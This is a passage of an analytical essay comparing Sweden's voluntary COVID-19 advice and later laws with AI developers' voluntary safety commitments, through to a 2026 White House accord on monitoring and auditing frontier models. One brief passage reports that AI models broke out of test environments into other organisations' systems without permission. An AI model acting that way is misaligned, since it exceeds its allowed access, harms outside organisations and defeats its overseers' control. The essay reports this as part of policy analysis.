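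Turkey imposed a binding curfew on people aged 65 and over. Altindag, Erten and Keskin (2022), in *Mental Health Costs of Lockdowns*, compared people on either side of the age limit. As they report on the GlobalDev blog, those under curfew went out about one fewer day a week, a fall of 43 per cent, and were 24 to 30 percentage points more likely never to leave home. This suggests that a strict law can change behaviour considerably more than advice. But days spent outside are a different measure from visits to crowded places, and Turkey differs from Sweden in many ways besides its curfew.

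### Advice followed by mandates in Norway

Norwegian authorities often issued advice and then made it compulsory days or weeks later, so researchers could observe the same people under both advice and mandates. *Effects of non-compulsory and mandatory COVID-19 interventions on travel distance and time* (Kamineni, Engø-Monsen and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the country's largest mobile operator to study these changes in 2021.

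For local rules, the researchers used *synthetic difference-in-differences*, a version of difference-in-differences in which they weight the comparison cities so that their combined trend before the new rule runs parallel to the trend in the city under study. The table gives the estimated changes in average distance from home, as a percentage of its level in a reference period, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

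| City | What the advice asked for | After the advice | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | Home working, fewer social contacts, masks | −6 (−12 to 0) | −3 (−3 to −3) |
| Bergen | Masks, at most 10 people in a home | −1 (−21 to 18) | −4 (−5 to −3) |
| Trondheim | Masks | +3 (−1 to 7) | −5 (−6 to −5) |

In Bergen and Trondheim, the mandates reduced travel distance but the advice had no clear effect. In the smaller city of Tromsø, the advice seems to have done more than the mandate. Kamineni and colleagues conclude that advice may be enough in less populated areas, while mandates reduce mobility further in cities.

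A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that the cities gave different advice. Of the three, only Tromsø asked people to work from home and see fewer others. Trondheim's advice was only about masks, and there is no obvious reason why someone who agrees to wear a mask should travel less. When masks became compulsory and distance travelled fell, people may have taken the new rule as a sign that the outbreak was getting worse, or may have disliked shopping in a mask. The Trondheim result is therefore weak evidence about whether people ignore advice to stay at home.

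The intervals are also likely to be unreliable, because there are only three comparison cities. Bergen's interval is 39 points wide for the advice but 2 points wide for the mandate that followed within days, although the comparison cities were the same.

The study also covers national rules from December 2021, when the government first recommended home working and fewer close contacts and then, on 15 December, made home working compulsory. Distance travelled fell across the country after the recommendation. In Bergen and Trondheim it fell again after the mandate, by more than it had after the recommendation. Everywhere, time spent away from home fell more after the mandate than after the recommendation. But these are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and the week used to represent the mandate is 2 to 8 January, when many people are still on holiday or easing back into work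 even without a pandemic. The researchers describe these results as associations, not as cause and effect.

Because the advice always came first, the people most willing to cooperate had already changed their behaviour when the mandate arrived. The estimate for the mandate therefore measures its effect only on the remaining people, and a mandate without earlier advice would probably have had a larger effect. Despite these problems, the Norwegian results make it hard to believe that advice achieves everything a law could. At least in the cities, some people seem to have waited until they had to act.

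### What American shops can and cannot show

People often cite American evidence to argue that legal orders hardly mattered. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone data on customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by 60 per cent between the start of March and the middle of April 2020. States and counties issued stay-at-home orders at different times during this period, and some places had none.

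Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute about 7 of those points to government orders. Governments tended to issue orders where and when people were already frightened, so simply comparing businesses with and without an order makes nearly the whole fall look like an effect of the orders. They therefore compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on different sides of a county or state border. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not.

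Several other findings fit this account. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, and fell further in counties with more deaths. Customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, as people avoiding infection would. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research Update: Drivers of Economic Decline* gives a similar figure, 8.9 per cent, for the reduction in activity caused by government orders later in the pandemic.

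The comparison doesn't show how many of the other 53 points were due to official advice, though, because they include the effects of everything that was the same on both sides of the border, including fear, news, employers' decisions and any advice that reached both towns. The result would be the same whether fear caused 50 of those points and advice 3, or advice caused 50 and fear 3. Spending fell by similar amounts in Denmark, which closed businesses by law, and in Sweden, which mostly didn't, but this doesn't show that Swedes were responding to advice either.

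The border comparison may also understate the orders' effect. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households might see an order as a signal of how severe the outbreak is. If people in Davenport stayed at home because they had heard about the order in Moline, the difference between the two towns would be smaller than the order's effect in Moline. Recommendations can send the same kind of signal.

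### A request without penalties in Japan

Japan is a closer parallel to Sweden. On 7 April 2020 its government declared a state of emergency in Tokyo and six other prefectures and asked residents to cut social interaction by 70 to 80 per cent, with no fines or arrests for those who went out. It extended the request to the other 40 prefectures on 16 April. For nine days, the request applied in Tokyo but not in Tochigi, 100 kilometres to the north, although people in both could follow the same national news.

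Watanabe and Yabu (2021), in *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, used such differences in timing to separate an "intervention effect", people's response to being asked, from an "information effect", their response to what they learned about the epidemic. They estimate that the request itself reduced outings by 8.5 per cent. At the peak on 1 May, Tokyo residents' outings were 55 per cent below their January level. The emergency request accounted for 7 of those percentage points, school closures for 5, and information, including the daily number of infections, for 42. Chang and Yamamoto (2023), in *Intervention and information effects at the individual level during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used a household survey and also found that information contributed much more than emergency requests.

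A request in Japan thus had about the same measured effect as a binding order in the United States. Watanabe and Yabu reasonably consider the effect large for a request, while Goolsbee and Syverson reasonably consider it small for an order. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Japanese one is for leaving home and the American one is for visiting businesses.

The 8.5 per cent is probably too low an estimate of the declaration's total effect. In one version of Watanabe and Yabu's model, the announcements of 7 and 16 April raised their measure of staying at home by about 11 points throughout the country, including in prefectures not yet under the request. They classify this as an effect of information. But if people stayed at home because they heard the government declare an emergency, the declaration caused that change too, unless other news that week would have had the same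 result. The Swedish advice may have worked in the same indirect way, and comparing people on either side of the age-70 cut-off would not reveal it.

Employers also seem to have been important. The intervention effect was larger on weekdays than at weekends. Watanabe and Yabu interpret this as a sign that companies responded to the government by shortening hours and having staff work from home. They suggest that a company may not want to send its staff home while its business partners keep their offices open, but may be willing if it expects them to do the same. A public request can change every company's expectation at once. Social pressure is another possible explanation, since volunteer "self-restraint police" criticised people who went out. Watanabe and Yabu do not test either explanation.

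In a second paper, which divides the data by age, Watanabe and Yabu (2021) found that the request had a smaller effect on older people, who were in most danger. Information about the epidemic had a larger effect on them at weekends and on holidays. One would expect this if people at high risk respond to the risk itself, while many younger people stay at home because their employers have responded to the government.

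### How newspapers passed on the advice

Most Swedes probably learned about the agency's advice from the media, since few can have read its notices. Garz and Zhuang tested whether newspaper coverage affected movement between March and December 2020, using Google's movement figures for each municipality. Annual subscriptions meant that most readers had chosen their paper before the pandemic, so the results do not simply reflect worried people choosing papers with more coverage of the virus.

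The harder problem is that a local outbreak both frightens people and leads the local paper to print more about the virus, so the researchers used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was the number of excess deaths across a newspaper's whole circulation area, after allowing for deaths in the reader's own municipality. In Karlsborg, for example, 48 per cent of households subscribe to *Skaraborgs Allehanda*, but they make up only 8 per cent of its subscribers. If people die elsewhere in the area, the paper is likely to print more about the virus, and readers in Karlsborg see this coverage even if their own town has no outbreak.

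One additional article that reaches every household reduces visits to workplaces by 0.16 percentage points when estimated without the instrument and by 1.09 points with it, about seven times as much. Garz and Zhuang argue that the estimates differ because the instrument picks out articles about nearby outbreaks, which persuade readers more than the average article does. People in Karlsborg may instead hear about deaths in the next town from relatives or colleagues and stay at home for that reason. The result holds when the researchers control for the severity of the epidemic in the wider commuting region, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

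The average household was exposed to about four such articles a day. Multiplying this by the two estimates gives a very rough total effect of 0.6 to 4 percentage points. Workplace visits on ordinary working days averaged 19 per cent below their baseline, so coverage probably mattered but was not the main reason visits fell.

Articles that mentioned working from home had three to four times the effect of those that didn't, and articles with more explicit instructions also had more effect. Articles that referred to the Public Health Agency, the Prime Minister or the Minister for Health reduced workplace visits by 0.35 points each, while articles that referred to medical experts had almost no effect. Garz and Zhuang suspect this is because the articles that referred to experts used more difficult language. These comparisons do not use the instrument, so they are weaker evidence than the main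 result.

This is some of the best evidence that the advice itself mattered, beyond the bad news that came with it. If readers had responded only to fear, it is unclear why a reminder to work from home would have had any further effect. But the study can't measure the effect of issuing the advice, because it removes everything that affected the whole country on a given day, including every national recommendation. It measures only the additional effect of local coverage.

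### What trust adds

High trust in public authorities is a popular explanation for why Swedes followed advice. Bonander and colleagues write that it may have contributed to the success of the recommendation for over-70s, and Kamineni and colleagues say something similar about Norway, but neither study tests this. People aged 69 and 70 presumably trust the agency about equally, so comparing them can show that the advice worked but not that trust was the reason. Bonander and colleagues also cite international research in which people's beliefs about whether a measure works influenced compliance more than their trust in institutions did.

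Garz and Zhuang provide a little indirect evidence. Factual articles about the virus reduced movement, but opinion pieces did not. In surveys they cite, 43 per cent of Swedes had fairly or very high confidence in their local paper's coverage of the pandemic, compared with 22 per cent for journalists' comments on it. This fits the idea that people act on sources they trust, although factual articles also contain more information to act on.

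Trust may also affect what people understand by a recommendation. *Anxiety, Compassion and Pride* reports that Prime Minister Stefan Löfven told the public in a rare televised speech on 22 March that they were expected to follow the agency's recommendations. In a country where people usually do what such an agency asks, this may have been enough to get them to comply. Trust may therefore limit how far the Swedish result applies elsewhere, even if it was not the main cause of compliance in Sweden.

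### How much the second premise can bear

The evidence supports a weaker version of the second premise, that the recommendations caused some of the change in March 2020. Researchers who have separated the effect of advice or a request from that of the threat of the virus have found modest effects: 13 per cent fewer visits to crowded places among Swedes of 70, 8.5 per cent fewer outings in Japan, and between nothing and about 6 per cent less distance travelled in three Norwegian cities. None of these estimates is for the general advice that Stockholm's commuters received.

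The true share for March could be larger, since these methods miss much of the effect advice has by alarming people, prompting employers to act or giving newspapers a clear message to repeat. It could also be smaller, because movement had started to fall before the agency called for home working. A "substantial" effect is therefore possible but unproven. Effects of roughly this modest size are a better starting point for applying the Swedish case to AI developers than the whole 38 per cent.

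## Whether advice was enough, and where Sweden used law

Even if the advice changed people's behaviour, it may not have changed it enough. Phone records can show whether people moved less, but whether that was enough depends on the goal and on what other measures would have achieved. Several teams of economists have estimated that a Swedish lockdown would have prevented many infections and deaths in the first wave, but most of their estimates rest on two or three weeks of poor data. The Swedish Government gradually formed its own view of whether advice was enough, and by January 2021 it had replaced part of the advice with law, mainly for businesses that serve the public.

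### Estimating a lockdown that never happened

Nobody can observe a Sweden that locked down, so researchers construct one from countries that did. The *synthetic control method* compares one country with a weighted average of others, with the weights chosen so that the average resembles that country as closely as possible before their policies diverged. For any later day, the calculation is:

Gap = Swedish outcome − (w₁ × outcome in country 1 + w₂ × outcome in country 2 + …)

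The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If Sweden and the weighted average had similar epidemics until mid-March, and Sweden then had twice as many infections, the method attributes the difference to the lockdowns.

In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) estimated that a nine-week lockdown in Sweden would have reduced infections by about 75 per cent and deaths by about 38 per cent. They compared Sweden with an average of other countries, built from a pool of 13 in western Europe to match Sweden on population, the share of people living in towns, and infections over 13 days early in the outbreak. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway make up nearly all of that average.

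The three economists described an earlier version of the study on VoxEU. Sweden recorded 28,864 new infections between 18 March and 17 May 2020, while the synthetic Sweden had 15,108, or 48 per cent fewer. The synthetic Sweden also had 34 per cent fewer deaths, 2,438 instead of 3,669. The later journal version used much the same method but estimated a 75 per cent reduction in infections.

Recorded infections are a weak basis for this comparison because Sweden tested so few people. From 12 March it tested only care staff and people ill enough to need hospital treatment, and it did not offer everyone a free test until June. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo therefore used eight indicators in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*. These include the share of tests that were positive and a count of deaths adjusted to match *excess mortality*,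 which is deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They estimate that by 17 May a lockdown would have reduced infections by 61 per cent and deaths by 40 per cent.

The two teams disagree about how soon a lockdown's benefit would have appeared. Born and colleagues put it at three to four weeks and suggest the delay arose because Swedes were already keeping their distance. Latour and colleagues find a benefit after about a week when they use the share of positive tests, and they attribute the longer delay to slow testing. If they are right, the delay is weak evidence of voluntary restraint. Google's movement data are better evidence, showing that people in both Sweden and the comparison countries began to move less about ten days before the assumed start of the lockdown.

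Born and colleagues attribute Sweden's smaller fall in movement to *external harm*, which is harm to people other than the person deciding. Someone who goes to a party considers their own risk of infection, but may not give full weight to the people they could infect afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but the study measures only the difference in movement, not its cause. Swedes may also have gone out more because the Public Health Agency had told people without symptoms to carry on with their usual activities.

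### The objection from school holidays

Four of the five synthetic control studies of Sweden match it to other countries on only 13 to 25 days of data. Herby (2026), in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, argues that this is far too short. Two countries may report the same number of cases for a fortnight while one has ten times as many undetected infections. Their epidemics will then diverge whatever their governments do, and the method will wrongly attribute the difference to policy. The results also vary widely with the set-up. For the published study by Born and colleagues, Herby lists estimates from 27 to 77 per cent for infections and from 26 to 82 per cent for deaths.

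Herby tested the method using the Swedish winter school holidays. Stockholm's holiday was in week 9, the last week of February, when the virus was spreading unnoticed in Alpine ski resorts. Other regions had theirs in week 7, 8 or 10. Herby divided Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week and estimated how a lockdown would have changed excess mortality in each. The estimated benefit was large in the week-9 regions and much smaller in the other three, where by the end of the summer it was negative, implying that a lockdown would have increased deaths. Since all four had the same policy, Herby concludes that the method was mostly measuring how much virus people had brought home.

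The timing of the holidays mattered. Andersson (2022), in *Frivillig anpassning eller tvingande restriktioner*, reports that from late March to mid-May 2020 deaths were 40 to 120 per cent above normal in the Swedish counties with a week-9 holiday, and between 2 per cent below and 16 per cent above normal in the other counties.

But the same policy can have different effects in different places. Closing bars prevents many infections in a city where the virus is widespread and hardly any where it is rare. So we would also expect a large benefit around Stockholm and a small one elsewhere if lockdowns worked. Herby accepts that the test does not rule out a real benefit in the Stockholm region.

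The test also matches Sweden to other countries on mortality up to February 2020, before the virus had spread there. It therefore counts most against *The unseen toll*, which also relies on mortality, and less against Born and colleagues and Latour and colleagues, who matched on early infections. But because so few people were tested for the virus, their match may not have been much better.

Herby also objects that chance could explain the results. Researchers can check this by treating each comparison country in turn as the exception and counting how often a gap as large as Sweden's appears. In *The unseen toll*, it appeared in at least 4 of the 29 comparison countries. Including Sweden, that is at least 5 out of 30, a p-value of about 0.17 or more. Researchers usually want less than 0.05. Three of the five studies report no such test.

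Herby also points out that some studies find fewer deaths within two weeks of a lockdown, even though COVID-19 deaths occur 26 days after infection on average. This objection applies less to Latour and colleagues, who start counting deaths 18 days after the lockdown begins.

A lockdown in mid-March 2020 would probably have prevented some deaths, especially around Stockholm. But these studies are not reliable enough to show whether it would have prevented 10 per cent of deaths or 40 per cent.

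### What Sweden's low excess mortality shows

People who think advice was enough often point to total deaths over a longer period. The Coronavirus Commission reports that Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest in Europe, although its death rate in the spring of 2020 was at times among the highest. Herby describes the two-year figure as broadly comparable with those of the other Nordic countries, but notes that it depends on the model and on which earlier years are used as the baseline.

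Sweden looks worse when compared with its neighbours in 2020 alone. According to Andersson, Swedish mortality that year was 2.6 per cent above normal, while Finland's was 4.6 per cent below and Norway's 5.5 per cent below. Sweden did better than Spain, at 10.2 per cent above normal, and Poland, at 12.7 per cent above.

None of these totals isolates the effect of advice. The two-year figure covers a first wave when Sweden relied mostly on recommendations, a second when it imposed many more legal restrictions, and a year when people were getting vaccinated. Andersson uses an index of government restrictions to show that from the summer of 2020 Sweden had at least as many as the other Nordic countries, and that Finland and Norway had fewer on average over the whole year. The index also counts information campaigns and appeals to stay at home, so it doesn't measure legal restrictions alone. Still,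 it is misleading to treat Sweden's two-year record as the result of a purely voluntary policy.

Andersson concludes that additional restrictions reduced excess mortality only slightly, while their economic cost rose quickly. This conclusion warrants some caution because governments tend to tighten restrictions when deaths are rising, so a simple comparison across countries can make restrictions look useless even when they helped.

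### The Commission's verdict

The Commission supported voluntary advice in general but thought Sweden should have closed many indoor venues in mid-March 2020. It reasoned that recommendations "must not stand in the way of more rigorous action" in critical phases, such as when a virus is first entering the country.

The Commission based this on the precautionary principle, which it explained with the example of a fire service that sends enough vehicles for a large fire and recalls some if the fire is small. The Public Health Agency instead wanted evidence before it acted. The Commission thought early closures would have slowed the virus and given the authorities time to understand the situation. It also found it "remarkable" that the limit on public gatherings did not fall from 500 people to 50 until 29 March.

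The Commission was much less convinced by long or repeated lockdowns. It argued that they severely restricted freedom, had led to protests abroad, and were of uncertain benefit, since many countries that used them had worse outcomes than Sweden. The comparison with other countries is weaker than the other arguments, because a country with a severe epidemic has more reason to lock down again.

The Commission also criticised the travel advice as vague. Before Easter 2020 the authorities asked people to think about whether their trip was necessary, and the Commission would have preferred "stay at home this Easter". That wording is much clearer but has no more legal force, so the authorities could have made the advice more effective without making it compulsory.

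Some people would have found the advice no easier to follow if it had been worded more clearly or enforced with fines. As the Commission noted, a care worker cannot work from home, and someone who lives with elderly parents meets them every evening.

### From advice to law

Sweden added binding rules in several steps after March 2020, and went back to advice in between.

| From | Measure | Who had to act | Standing |
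|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2020 | No public gatherings or events above 50 people | Organisers | Binding |
| 1 July 2020 | Prevent crowding, under a new restaurant law | Restaurants, bars, cafés | Binding: orders, fines, closure |
| October 2020 | Avoid shops, gyms and contact outside the household, in some regions | Residents | Advice |
| October 2020 | Make it possible for visitors and staff to follow the advice, in some regions | Shops, sports facilities, workplaces | Advice |
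| 20 November 2020 | No alcohol served after 10 p.m., and from 24 December after 8 p.m. | Licensed premises | Binding |
| Late autumn 2020 | No public gatherings or events above 8 people | Organisers | Binding |
| 24 December 2020 | At most four people in a party, with a metre between parties | Restaurants, bars, cafés | Binding |
| 10 January 2021 | Limit visitor numbers, under the pandemic law | Shops, gyms, swimming pools | Binding |

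Sweden's restaurant rules of March 2020 were binding but hard to enforce. *En ny lag om tillfälliga smittskyddsåtgärder på serveringsställen* (Regeringen, 2020), the Swedish Government's bill for a new restaurant law, explains why. Municipal inspectors visited restaurants but had no power to act on what they found. They had to refer a crowded bar to the regional infectious disease doctor, who could order it to close but could not attach a fine to the order, and could do nothing more if the owner refused. The epidemic had already overloaded these doctors, and their association said they were not staffed for this work.

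The Government's main reason for the law was that crowding remained a problem in some places two months after the rules took effect. Inspectors had found that guests often kept their distance early in the evening but stopped as they got drunk. Crowding varied across the country, and the municipality of Hudiksvall had seen little.

The new law, *Lag om tillfälliga smittskyddsåtgärder på serveringsställen* (Svensk författningssamling, 2020), took effect on 1 July and made municipalities responsible for enforcement. A municipality could enter the premises and, with immediate effect, order changes or prohibit an activity. It could also set a *vite*, a sum the business would have to pay if it disobeyed the order.

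The restaurants' trade association, Visita, agreed that legislation might be needed, but asked for clearer rules and for restrictions that went no further than necessary. When the Government later proposed extending the law to September 2021, Visita objected that it was too early to know whether an extension would be needed. In *Fortsatt giltighet av lagen om tillfälliga smittskyddsåtgärder på serveringsställen* (Regeringen, 2021), the Government replied that early decisions make it easier for businesses to plan. It also cited high infection rates, the strain on hospitals and new variants of the virus.

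In a survey by the trade union Naturvetarna, 13 per cent of food inspectors said that someone had threatened them while they were checking restaurants under the law. More than half said that these checks had made their working environment worse.

When infections rose again in October 2020, the authorities first tried stricter advice region by region, starting with Uppsala. Krisinformation.se's *Stricter general advice announced for Stockholm, Västra Götaland and Östergötland* describes the version that applied in those three counties from 29 October. The advice asked people to stay away from gyms, museums and all shops except grocers and pharmacies, and to avoid physical contact with anyone outside their household if possible. It was much more specific than the March advice but still carried no penalty.

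Three weeks later, some doctors in Uppsala thought the advice had failed. Weekly cases and hospital patient numbers had both more than doubled since it began, according to the NZ Herald. Fredrik Sund, who headed the city's infectious diseases clinic, called on television for a national lockdown and said the recommendations were "too toothless". Johan Nöjd, the regional infectious disease doctor, guessed that 20 to 40 per cent of people were not listening at all. The health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected a lockdown law and argued that the recommendations had already shut down large parts of society.

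Rising infections are weak evidence that people ignored the advice, since infections might have risen even faster without it. Nöjd's estimate was an impression based on reports of crowded buses and private parties. But a café owner in Uppsala described a pattern that fits the doctors' account. His café was very quiet for three or four days after the advice began, then customers returned until business was almost normal. It was empty again after Sund's television appearance, although no rule had changed. One café proves little, but the pattern is what we would expect if people were responding more to alarm than to the advice itself.

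The Government soon tightened the law by restricting alcohol and limiting public events to eight people. The Coronavirus Commission noted that it did so without a prior request from the Public Health Agency, which had led the response until then. In its interim report, the Commission also criticised the authorities for adopting measures in the second wave that they had expressly rejected in the first, largely without citing new knowledge. It thought the reversals had probably confused the public and made people less likely to comply, though it did not object to the measures themselves.

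The temporary powers of spring 2020 lapsed unused, and the Government did not begin work on a replacement until August. The new pandemic law took effect on 10 January 2021. It allowed the Government to restrict shops, leisure and cultural venues, public transport, public events and places that people hire for private parties. Under the first rules, shops, gyms and swimming pools had to limit visitor numbers and arrange their premises so that people could keep a safe distance. Many had to calculate the maximum number of visitors they could admit at once.

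An amendment to the restaurant law came into force at the same time. It allowed the Government to limit opening hours and to close restaurants altogether if it judged other measures insufficient (Svensk författningssamling, 2021). The Government had to submit any closure to parliament within a week.

Regeringen's *Uppdrag att utveckla redovisningen av hur tillsyn enligt covid-19-lagen genomförs* (2021) says the pandemic law was meant to provide targeted protection without needlessly obstructing activities people can carry out safely. The county administrative boards, which represent the central government in each county, were responsible for enforcing it. One of them, Länsstyrelsen i Västmanland, had welcomed the proposed law because existing public order law did not give it the powers it needed. It also warned that the Government would have to weigh the new powers carefully against freedom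 of assembly and the freedom to run a business.

In March 2021 the Government ordered the boards to report how many inspections they had made, how many orders they had issued and whether they had attached fines. Länsstyrelsen Gävleborg's *Enheten för tillsyn covid-19* (2022) counts 1,246 supervisory actions in Gävleborg county between January and September 2021, carried out by a unit that began with three officers and recruited six more. The total includes visits, checks from the office, follow-ups and advice to businesses, so it measures how much supervision the county did, not how often businesses broke the rules.

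### Businesses and individuals

Sweden imposed legal restrictions on businesses sooner and more tightly than on individuals. Restaurants had to follow binding rules from the first month of the pandemic, and shops and gyms from January 2021. Even then, individuals would not normally be fined for ignoring the advice on seeing friends. According to a Swedish government memorandum, the pandemic law allowed fines on individuals for breaking two kinds of ban: on gathering in groups above a certain size, or on being in a specified place, such as a crowded park.

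The Government's stated reasons for using law were mostly about the places where people met. In restaurants, many strangers spend a long time close together in a small space, and the owner can remove tables or redesign the entrance, which guests cannot do. The Government also wrote in its June 2020 bill that most individuals and businesses were keen to follow the agency's recommendations and rules, so Sweden's use of law is not evidence that the Government thought businesses less willing to cooperate than individuals. The law applied mainly to businesses that received the public, not to ordinary offices, so an employer deciding whether staff should work from home still had only advice to follow.

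This makes Sweden a poor source of evidence on how companies respond to advice alone. Restaurants, the businesses that worried the Government most in the spring, had a legal duty almost from the start, and some were still crowded until inspectors could enforce it better. Shops in Stockholm are a closer case because they received formal advice in late October 2020 and had no legal cap on visitors until January. But the authorities were also asking customers to stay away from shops during those ten weeks, so a shop may have been uncrowded because its owner followed the advice or because customers did.

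## What AI developers have promised and what stands behind it

The argument's third premise is that AI developers' voluntary commitments resemble the Swedish recommendations in form. They do in one respect, since most carry no penalty. But the Public Health Agency used its own expertise to advise other people, whereas developers help write their own promises and hold most of the evidence on whether they keep them. California and the European Union have also backed some of these promises with legal duties. Those promises are therefore more like Swedish general advice, which explained a legal duty, but less useful as evidence of what companies do without law.

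### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous capabilities before release, with outside experts as well as their own staff
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
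- make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- give priority to research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with large social problems, such as disease and climate change

Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* points out that the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available. They therefore did not require any company to change a product already on sale.

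The promise to test also did not commit companies to act on the results. A company that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon could release it anyway without breaking the promise.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 partly filled this gap. Each company promised to publish risk thresholds and explain how it would stay below them. A threshold is the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable unless it could reduce it. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all. The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

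The Seoul promise is the most demanding one that so many developers have made together, but each company sets its own thresholds. One company might withhold any model that helps a biology student reproduce a known pathogen, while another might withhold only models that help an expert design a new one. Both could keep the promise, although the second would release models that the first would withhold.

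The thresholds appear in *safety frameworks*, developers' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. Anthropic published one in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, while a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for judgment, but outsiders can still tell what kind of finding should delay a release.

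### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

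1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
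4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The clause about breaking into systems responds to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got from a test environment into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar ones.

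The accord is under 400 words. It deals much more with who should check a developer's controls than with what those controls should be. It contains no capability threshold and no promise to withhold a model, and in that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments. Its provisions for an external auditor and a board committee go further than the 2023 commitments. However, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. For those steps, the accord may change little even if every signatory complies.

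Trump called the accord "morally binding". The phrase has no legal meaning, and the administration announced no way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump's phrase is a little like the Swedish agency lawyer's description of general advice as "in between regulations and recommendations". Both phrases convey what officials expect, but neither makes it unlawful to ignore the commitments or the advice.

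Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch where the others agreed the accord. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments. The accord has no Chinese signatory, whereas the Seoul commitments had at least one.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on one with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

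| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

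These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor and should get a yes or no answer. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and release a new model in January, before the auditor has examined anything. The board review is only an aim. A developer that already has a safety team may be able to meet the first deadline without hiring anyone.

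LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which seems more accurate.

LaCasse also reports that several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain the same week, after talks that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and, this time, Microsoft. They agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding, and wording this broad would be hard to enforce even if they were.

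### Welcome and criticism

Much of the praise for the accord came from people who prefer self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The engineering professor Shri Narayanan told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in making their models safer.

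David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, compared the lunch to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference at which 44 countries redesigned the international monetary system. The comparison is generous, because Bretton Woods produced treaties and two permanent institutions, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

Some signatories were more restrained. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start, and Elon Musk of xAI said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

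The same article quotes a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish companies that failed to comply. His objection does not settle whether such commitments change behaviour, because Stockholm commuters who ignored the recommendations were also unlikely to be punished. Barbry also thought that companies could not simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation were growing. A week before the accord, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

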